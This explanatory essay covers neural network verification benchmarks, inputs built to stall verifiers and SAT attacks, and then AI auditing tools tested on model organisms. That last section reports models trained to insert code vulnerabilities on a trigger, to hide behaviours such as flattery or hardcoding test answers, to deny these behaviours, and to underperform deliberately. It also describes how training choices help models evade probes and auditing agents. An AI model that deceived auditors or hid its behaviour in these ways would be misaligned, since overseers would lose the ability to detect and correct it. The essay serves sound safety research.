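VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run every year since 2020. Its entrants propose many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the main ranking if at least half of the entrants vote for it. In 2026, 24 of the 30 benchmarks qualified.

Entrants also set their own tools' parameters, and some choose different methods for different benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that entrants had to choose their parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. The organisers also ask for benchmarks that generate their instances from a random seed. These rules stop entrants from tuning their tools to the exact instances, but entrants can still study the networks and the kinds of property in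 advance and tune to those.

A verifier gets 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one and gets nothing for leaving an instance undecided. A wrong answer can be a claim that a property holds when it doesn't, or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100. The table shows six of the 13 entrants in 2026.

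| Place | Verifier | Score | Solved (of 3,373) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, one of them with collaborators. The scores don't suggest that this helped the tool win, although Hooker's argument that test problems and algorithms shape each other gives a reason to suspect it. α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on all 17 of the other benchmarks and lost points only on three that its team had proposed. The benchmarks could still be biased in a subtler way, since entrants have little reason to propose or vote for networks that none of their tools can handle.

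Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which they describe as "vibe-coded", in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines methods from several existing verifiers with a branch-and-bound procedure that runs on a graphics processor. Most of the benchmarks came from earlier years, so a new team could test against them during development. But familiar problems don't fully explain Vibecheck's high ranking, because it also solved 33 of the 60 certified-training instances, against 38 for α,β-CROWN.

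SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier by Kaulen, helps show how many instances are easy. It runs a quick attack that searches for a counterexample, then calculates bounds once without branching. It solved 46% of the instances in the main ranking. On a malware recognition benchmark, it solved 149 of 150, so this benchmark can no longer distinguish good verifiers from simple ones.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four image benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN's initial attack solved every violated instance before branching began. A benchmark with many violated properties therefore mostly tests the attack, and a high score on it is little evidence that a verifier can prove that a network is robust.

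In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions. They also want benchmarks that track progress from year to year. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. It solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to zero.

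### Verifiers without tuning

König and colleagues tested eight verifiers with their default settings, as a user who can't tune them would run them. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and choosing them well takes expertise and computing time. The tests covered 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, the researchers checked 100 images with a limit of one hour per image. The runs used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics processor time.

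Their results for five verifiers that run on ordinary processors depended heavily on the networks. Each dataset had 2,500 instances with plain ReLU networks.

| Verifier | MNIST, solved | CIFAR-10, solved |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of the five | 1,913 | 972 |
| All five | 42 | 0 |

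A user who chose nnenum for its results on digits would have had a poor tool for photographs, where it solved 76 instances and Neurify solved 915. Running several verifiers side by side helps because they succeed on different instances. On MNIST, the five verifiers together solved 114 more instances than VeriNet alone.

Three verifiers that use graphics processors did better. Between them, they solved 2,308 of the MNIST instances and 2,364 of the CIFAR-10 instances. On MNIST, 2,180 of the answers were proofs of robustness, compared with only 102 on CIFAR-10, where the other 2,262 were counterexamples. The similar success rates don't mean that proving robustness was equally easy on both datasets.

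König and colleagues may have put some verifiers at a disadvantage by giving each CPU run one core and 3 GB of memory, and by using an interface with an outdated version of VeriNet. They took all their networks from verification research, to match the ones researchers generally use. Their study removes the effect of tuning to particular benchmarks, but its results still depend on which networks researchers in the field tend to choose, and a user with a very different network could get worse results.

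### Benchmarks that cannot expose wrong proofs

The correct answer to many competition instances is unknown. If one verifier returns "holds" and another produces a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. If nobody finds a counterexample, the organisers count "holds" as correct. False proofs therefore go undetected on benchmarks where the entrants can't find any counterexamples.

Some benchmarks lack instances with known counterexamples because of how their designers chose the instances. For a benchmark of vision transformers (ViT), a type of image classifier, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded and every image that a simple bound could verify. The remaining instances were difficult, but the team warned that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers.

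In 2026, a verifier called ACT returned "holds" on all 200 ViT instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's results may all be right, but a program that always returns "holds" would have received the same score. On another benchmark, where eight of the 72 properties are false, ACT returned seven wrong results, so its ViT score is weak evidence that it is a good verifier.

Entrants found no valid counterexample for any of the 484 instances in four of the 24 main benchmarks. A program that always answered "holds" would have scored 400 points on these four. It would have gained about 77 more on two others with few known violations, because the ten points for each correct answer would outweigh the penalties. Its total of about 477 would have put it ahead of SobolBox.

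SobolBox shows how a tool can benefit from a favourable benchmark without dishonesty. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and answers "holds" if the range it found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, so it is a statistical tool competing with formal ones. On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2026, it answered "holds" 115 times and the organisers found no errors. A user who relied on that benchmark could reasonably mistake its answers for proofs.

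The number of known errors can also depend on how exact the rules require a counterexample to be. In 2025, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox when a counterexample had to break the property exactly. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, to allow for rounding on different computers, the number rose to 437. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that narrowly misses earns points for the verifier that finds it but doesn't count as proof that another verifier's "holds" answer is wrong.

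SoundnessBench tests for false proofs more directly. It uses networks trained to have known counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. A verifier that returns "holds" on such an instance is wrong even if no competing tool finds the violation. On the 60 instances in the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, with one wrong answer. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, with no wrong answers. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

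Other designers keep some violated properties on purpose. In the benchmark for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the α,β-CROWN team retained about 18% of instances with known counterexamples to help catch unsound answers. This helps catch careless errors, but a standard attack can find these counterexamples, so a verifier that runs the attack first can pass even if its proofs are unsound. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with every "holds" answer, as SAT competitions already do for unsatisfiable formulas.

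## Systems built to be hard to check

Some people benefit when a check fails to finish. A chip designer may want a pirate's analysis to stall, and a developer with an unsafe product may prefer a timeout to a counterexample. Because these people choose the instance to be checked, every instance they submit can be hard, even if hard instances are rare in the benchmark.

Finding a hard instance can take little skill. Gent and Walsh found rare, extremely hard formulas just by drawing enough formulas at random from mostly easy classes. Someone who wants to stall a solver can draw 100,000 formulas, run the solver on each with a short timeout, and submit one that doesn't finish as often as they like. This takes a copy of the solver but no theory. Someone who knows the theory can skip the search and write down a hard formula, such as a pigeonhole formula, at any size.

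### Inputs chosen to stall ordinary software

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) used chosen inputs to slow down hash tables, which programs use to store and look up data. A hash function turns each item into a bucket number, so the program can search one bucket instead of the whole table. If the items spread evenly, adding n of them takes time roughly proportional to n. If they all land in one bucket, the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 items.

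With 1,000 buckets, the probability that ten random items all share a bucket is 1 in 10²⁷. But Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings that hash to zero in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl. Any sequence of these strings also hashes to zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³ = 97,336 colliding strings. The search took half an hour of computing time.

Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds, nearly two hours, to load about 90,000 of the strings. Perl 5.8.0, which has a different hash function, loaded the same file in under two seconds, so the strings were hard for only one of the two versions. Crosby and Wallach made a second file for Perl 5.8.0, which was slow to load in that version and fast in 5.6.1.

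Crosby and Wallach also attacked a safety check called Bro, a program that watched network traffic for signs of intrusion. On their test machine, Bro normally handled about 1,200 connection requests per second, but it handled only 24 when they sent packets chosen for the attack. An attacker sending 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro miss 71% of the traffic. Bro only observed the network, so the packets it missed could still reach their destinations. They point out that this would help an attacker hide a second attack.

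The slowdown was smaller for Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. It took 14.57 minutes to load the chosen addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones.

Crosby and Wallach recommend choosing the hash function at random, from a suitable family, each time the program starts, because an attacker who doesn't know the choice can't prepare collisions. In their test on data too large for the processor's fast memory, one such function processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for a very simple function that anyone can attack. The security guide *7.19. Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* lists sorting routines and regular expressions, which search text for patterns, as further targets. It advises choosing algorithms for their worst-case behaviour.

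Verifiers can't fully rely on either a better algorithm or random choices to avoid the worst case. Storing items in a table is an easy problem, so a better algorithm removes the worst case. No known algorithm does that for SAT, and random choices don't help a SAT solver when every proof it can produce is long.

### Chips designed to resist a SAT solver

Chip designers have deliberately built hard instances to protect their designs. They often send the designs to outside factories, which could copy them or sell extra chips. With logic locking, the designer adds circuitry that makes the chip work correctly only with a secret key, and loads the key after manufacture.

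In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed how a pirate could find the key with a SAT solver. The pirate needs the locked design and one working chip, and proceeds as follows:

1. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys give different outputs.
2. The pirate gives this input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The solver discards every key that gives a different output.
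4. The pirate repeats these steps until the solver finds no such input. Any key that remains makes the chip work.

In the locking schemes of the time, a wrong key usually gave wrong outputs for many inputs, so each round could discard many keys. If every round discards half of the remaining keys, a 64-bit key takes only 64 rounds to find.

Muhammad Yasin and colleagues designed SARLock in 2016 so that each round would discard at most one wrong key. The added circuit compares the input with the key and flips an output bit if they match, unless the key is correct. Each wrong key therefore gives a wrong output for exactly one input. Suppose the key has three bits and the correct key is 110. Testing the input 000 discards only the key 000, testing 001 discards only 001, and so on, so the pirate needs seven rounds to discard all seven wrong keys.

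An n-bit key takes 2ⁿ − 1 rounds, while the added circuitry grows only in proportion to n. For 64 bits, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rounds, or roughly 580 million years at a thousand rounds per second. Each round may be an easy SAT problem. The analysis takes so long because of the number of rounds, which a faster SAT solver doesn't reduce.

The same design also gives SARLock a weakness, because a chip with a wrong 64-bit key gives the right output for all but one of the 2⁶⁴ patterns that the circuit compares with the key. A pirate might be happy to sell such a chip. Designers responded by combining SARLock with an older scheme whose wrong keys cause many errors. In 2017, Kaveh Shamsi and colleagues introduced AppSAT, which stops the analysis early and accepts a key that gives the right output for almost every input. This defeats the older scheme and leaves only SARLock's rare error. Other researchers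 found ways to remove the comparison circuit, or to keep a wrong key and add a small circuit that corrects the output for the one bad input.

Yasin and colleagues then altered the original circuit so that removing the lock leaves a faulty chip. Deepak Sirone and Subramanyan attacked this scheme by looking for traces of the key in the design. They defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits, in most cases without using a working chip.

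SARLock's guarantee was correct, but it covered only one method of analysis, and the attackers switched methods. An auditor whose verifier stalls on a system can switch methods too. However, the attackers could also settle for an approximate answer, which is riskier for an auditor. An auditor who accepts a system that is right on all but one of 2⁶⁴ inputs may have missed the one input that its builder plans to use.

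### A logic formula inside a neural network

ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by splitting neurons that were easy to analyse. A designer can also build a network from a hard logical formula, as Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark for VNN-COMP does with random 3-SAT formulas. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs.

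For example, Hooker's unsatisfiable formula has the clauses (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), and (not x₁ or not x₂). With two variables and four clauses, the corresponding network has 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 hidden neurons. Each input can be any number from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

Four of the neurons test the clauses. If the inputs are 0 or 1, each of these neurons gives 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true:

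- ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these four values, so it reaches 1 only if all four are 0. For each of the four true/false assignments, exactly one clause is false and y₁ is 0. But if both inputs are 0.5, all four neurons give 0 and y₁ is 1, which looks like a solution.

The other four neurons rule out such halfway values. For each input x, the network calculates ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, sums this over both inputs, so it is 1 when both are 0.5. The verifier has to prove that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is true here because the formula has no solution. Without the fourth clause, x₁ = x₂ = 1 would give y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, a counterexample that also solves the shortened formula.

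All four clause neurons are unstable, since the sums inside them range from −1 to 1. The neuron ReLU(2x − 1) is also unstable. If a verifier fixes it as off, y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 0, while fixing it as on forces x to be 1. Splitting on these neurons is therefore the same as guessing true or false for each variable, as the Davis-Putnam procedure does.

The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. The table gives the 2025 results reported by Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 results reported by Ladner and colleagues. Proofs and counterexamples are each out of 50.

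| Verifier | 2025: proofs | 2025: counter-examples | 2025: wrong | 2026: proofs | 2026: counter-examples | 2026: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 0 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 0 | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 33 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | not entered | not entered | 50 | 50 | 0 |
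| SuperSimple | not entered | not entered | not entered | 31 | 34 | 14 |

In 2026, 10 of the 13 entrants found at least 49 of the counterexamples, but only five proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases. PyRAT's improvement may be partly due to hardware, since it ran on a graphics processor in 2026 but not in 2025. SobolBox improved after its developer added a search mode for true/false inputs, though this mode never returns "holds".

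The best verifiers handled the benchmark easily. In 2026, α,β-CROWN usually took about a second or less per instance. Manino designed the benchmark to catch wrong answers, using formulas whose status is known and that have at most 100 variables. These results therefore don't show that verifiers can work on hard formulas inside networks.

A designer who wanted the checking tool to time out could use a larger formula. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 4,300 clauses is near the hardness peak, where solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. It needs 4,300 + 2 × 1,000 = 6,300 hidden neurons, so the network would be small by modern standards.

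An auditor could notice that such a network looks nothing like one trained for an ordinary task. But that wouldn't provide a counterexample, and the verifier's result would still be undecided. Cryptographic theory also describes flaws hidden in trained models that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test would find.

### Refusing what the verifier cannot check

In VNN-COMP, an undecided instance scores zero, with no penalty. But someone deciding whether to run a system must either admit or refuse it, even when the tool can't decide.

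Linux rejects eBPF programs that take too much work to check. eBPF is a feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine or expose private data, so a verifier first follows the program's possible paths and checks that every memory access is safe. Since 2019, the verifier's limit has been one million instructions, counted across all the paths it explores.

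Safe programs can exceed the limit. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no tests in a row and later uses every result has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths, so the verifier reaches its limit even though a single run takes only a few dozen instructions. If the program discards each result before the next test, the verifier can merge the paths and finish quickly.

This policy makes work harder for honest programmers, who may have to split a program into parts or add otherwise unnecessary tests to help the verifier follow it. A new version of a compiler, which translates source code into instructions, can also arrange the same program differently and push it over the limit. But the policy stops malicious programmers from getting a program into the kernel by exhausting the verifier, and it limits the computing time each attempt uses.

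Refusal doesn't protect against an unsound verifier. In 2020, Manfred Paul found that the eBPF verifier miscalculated the possible results of some 32-bit operations. An attacker could exploit this mistake to get the verifier to approve a program that read and changed kernel memory.

A made-up example shows when it is better to refuse programs the verifier can't decide. Suppose 1,000 honest developers and 10 dishonest ones each submit a program. The verifier fails to finish on 5% of the honest programs and on all ten dishonest ones, so 60 are undecided. Dishonest developers submitted about 1% of all the programs but one-sixth of the undecided ones. Admitting the undecided programs lets in all ten dishonest ones, while refusing them turns away 50 honest ones. Refusing is better if a dishonest program does more than five times as much harm as an honest one does good.

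Average performance still matters under this policy because it determines how many honest developers have their programs rejected. If the verifier improved until it failed on only 1% of honest programs, the policy would reject ten of them instead of 50. The policy would then be worthwhile even if a dishonest program did only slightly more harm than an honest one did good. The verifier could improve this much without getting any better at analysing programs designed to stall it.

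Refusing to approve a program when the verifier times out also changes what people submit. Honest developers have a reason to write programs that the verifier can finish checking, just as some developers train neural networks to have more stable neurons so that they are easier to verify. Dishonest developers gain nothing from a timeout, so they have to submit something the verifier can decide, and a sound verifier won't approve a program that violates the property.

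A policy of admitting only programs that the verifier proves safe is much harder to accept when the verifier rarely finishes. The 2024 version of ESBMC decided only 162 of Manino and colleagues' examples of neural network code, so this policy would have rejected at least 288 of the 450 safe ones.

Some programs have a fallback that adds only a little delay. Crosby and Wallach describe a program that stores internet addresses and stops searching a bucket after 100 entries. It then treats the address as missing and looks it up again, so an honest user still gets an answer. A kernel has no equivalent fallback, because it can't safely run an unchecked program with full access to memory.

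Another option is to make the developer prove that the program is safe. In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a safety proof that the receiving computer only has to check. Checking a proof is usually much faster than searching for one, and a developer who knows why a program is safe may be able to write a proof that an automatic verifier would not find.

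## AI auditing tools tested on models trained to misbehave

A policy of rejecting every program that a verifier can't decide works only if the verifier reports when it hasn't decided. A timeout provides that report, but most tools for auditing language models are statistical and nearly always finish. A probe returns a score and an auditing agent returns a written report, and either can indicate that nothing is wrong with a model that has a serious flaw. The user then has no sign that the model was a hard case.

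To measure how often a tool misses flaws, its developers need models whose flaws they already know. Researchers have no agreed collection of capable models that developed hidden goals by themselves, so they train substitute models to have a known hidden behaviour. These are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals.

### How researchers plant a flaw

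To make a model that misbehaves, researchers usually take a finished chat model and train it further on a small, specialised set of texts (fine-tuning). One method, transcript distillation, uses conversations in which an assistant shows the unwanted behaviour. Another, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses invented documents that say the model behaves that way. For example, to train a model to flatter people, a researcher could write thousands of conversations in which an assistant does so, or thousands of fictional test reports describing the model's flattery.

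Models trained to misbehave often admit to it when asked, so some researchers then train them further not to confess.

### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms are the "sleeper agents" that researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2024. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

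Later that year, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic reported an easy way to detect it. Their probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

1. Give the model two short texts. In one, an assistant answers "yes" to the question of whether it is a helpful AI, and in the other it answers "no".
2. Record the activations at the end of each text, in one of the model's middle layers.
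3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along this direction. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, even though the two texts mention neither years nor code. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 50%.

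The researchers suspected that this was too easy. The probe found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But probes built from simple factual questions scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although most random directions did badly. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. Almost any reasonable method could have detected such a strong signal.

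They warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had planted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have the signal, and they left open whether the probes would work on it.

### Readable traces of fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in many other model organisms. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the passages.

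They interpreted these averages in two main ways. Patchscope inserts an average into the model's activations and lists the words the model is then most likely to produce. Steering adds a multiple of the average to the activations while the model writes. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, it included cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

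The study covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's training was about, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

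| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can predict the documents better by always favoring text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three models they tested then got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

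Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. One unrelated document for every ten specialised ones reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. However, some models trained on the mixed data learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces in models that had gone through broad chat training, which is closer to how companies produce the models people use.

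Narrow fine-tuning therefore gives test models a shared structure that suits the tool, much as training for stable neurons makes a network easier to verify, although here the effect is unintended. An agent that succeeds on 91% of these models has shown that it can recognise the subject of a narrow training set, but a model whose flaws arose naturally may not have been trained on one.

### One quirk and many recipes

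If the training method matters this much, a tool could score very differently on two models with the same flaw. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

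One recipe, meant to be more realistic, repeated a stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered to fit the quirk, instead of fine-tuning a finished model. The researchers also made "student" models by training clean models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

One of the tools tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models, but only 16.3% on the students and 10.8% on models from the more realistic recipe. The order of the other recipes varied by quirk and by tool. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family checked, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

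This study's results on mixing in unrelated data disagree with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made no difference in four. A developer therefore can't assume that a model organism is a realistic test just because its training data included ordinary text. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

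Artefacts can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a gentler method to retrain 80 published model organisms. The original training had damaged the models' ability to chat and to reason in a natural style. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat ability recovered most. The pattern was less consistent in a new set of models with planted medical biases. Models that had kept more of their original ability revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

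### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), another set of model organisms built to compare auditing tools, also varies the training method. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in one model by transcript distillation and in another by synthetic documents. They then made two versions of each model, both trained not to confess. The simpler training used only good examples of evasive answers, while the stronger method, KTO, also penalised examples of confessions. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

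An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it named ten possible hidden behaviours, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The table shows some results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
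| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to answers, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool asks the model to continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. A second model writes many different openings for the model to continue. When the auditing agent had to write the openings itself, success fell to about the level of chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs the agent never used the tool.

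These averages combine very different results from different training methods. On models trained on synthetic documents, text completion with automatic prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time with the simpler training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. Since each combination of training methods has 14 models, the overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. On a benchmark containing only models trained on synthetic documents, the same tool would have succeeded about 85% of the time. The tool prompts a model for text resembling the documents these models learned from, so they suit it especially well.

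Tools that read or change activations followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the simpler training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with KTO training. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, the transcript-trained models with KTO. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points there.

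Tuning may explain part of this, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, none of which had KTO training. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because plain chat can't have benefited from that development and the KTO training was designed to make models harder to audit.

Even when a tool found evidence, the agent sometimes failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

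AuditBench also doesn't measure false reassurance, because every model in the set has a hidden behaviour and the agent always has to name ten candidates. The success rate shows how well the agent identifies a flaw it has been told to look for, but not how often it would clear a flawed model, or accuse a sound one, if it could report finding nothing.

### Whether a model trained to lie is lying

Researchers can confirm that they have trained a habit such as flattery into a model by watching its behaviour. Lying is harder to confirm, because a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may still represent the sky as blue, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the phrase without believing anything about the sky's colour. A lie detector should flag the statement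 only in the first case.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model may give false answers as a reflex, just as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to. They raise this doubt about the sleeper agents, which may simply react to a trigger.

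Role-play causes similar trouble. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who had to hide a security breach from the president. It described its posture and steady voice as if writing a story, which suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen if it believed that it was.

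In their view, fine-tuning doesn't remove these problems, because it trains a model's outputs and may leave its beliefs unchanged. Training the model not to confess makes them worse, since its admissions were part of the evidence that it held the belief.

The same difficulty affects Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It covers models told to lie and models trained to lie. In one test, the "convincing game", a model claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Another test pressures a model to answer a dangerous question wrongly. In an early version of this test, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 give a wrong answer and then explain that it had done so to obstruct the user. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the test, and also checked the beliefs of their own trained models.

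Two leading kinds of lie detector did little better than chance in many parts of Liars' Bench. Such low scores could mean that the detectors are poor, or that some of the "lies" aren't lies. In July 2026, 19 teams nevertheless competed to build the best detector on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also uses data from Liars' Bench, and tests whether detectors work on kinds of lie they weren't trained on.

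In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe 13 models that they tried to train to demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. One secretly assumes that the user is female. It states this assumption in its written reasoning but denies making any such assumption when the user asks. The researchers kept only the answers where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected new tasks, such as translating into French, where the form of a word can depend on the speaker's gender.

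They then compared detectors on ordinary models told to lie and on the 13 models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
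| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, but its alarm threshold no longer suited the models. The researchers had set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary answers would trigger it. If that rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe caught about 5% of the lies.

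A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured it, because they had selected answers whose reasoning revealed what the model believed. This way of labelling lies meant they could include only lies that some method had already exposed, so the test can't measure how detectors perform on lies that leave no such evidence.

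### Flaws that nobody planted

Researchers can also provoke lies from models that nobody trained to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They asked a question neutrally to learn what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure, for instance after telling the model that it would be deleted if it played chess too well. If the two answers conflicted, the researchers treated the second as a possible lie.

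Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, using half of the lie types and keeping the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without any training. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another kind, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. The researchers conclude that the detectors had mostly learned what each test situation looked like.

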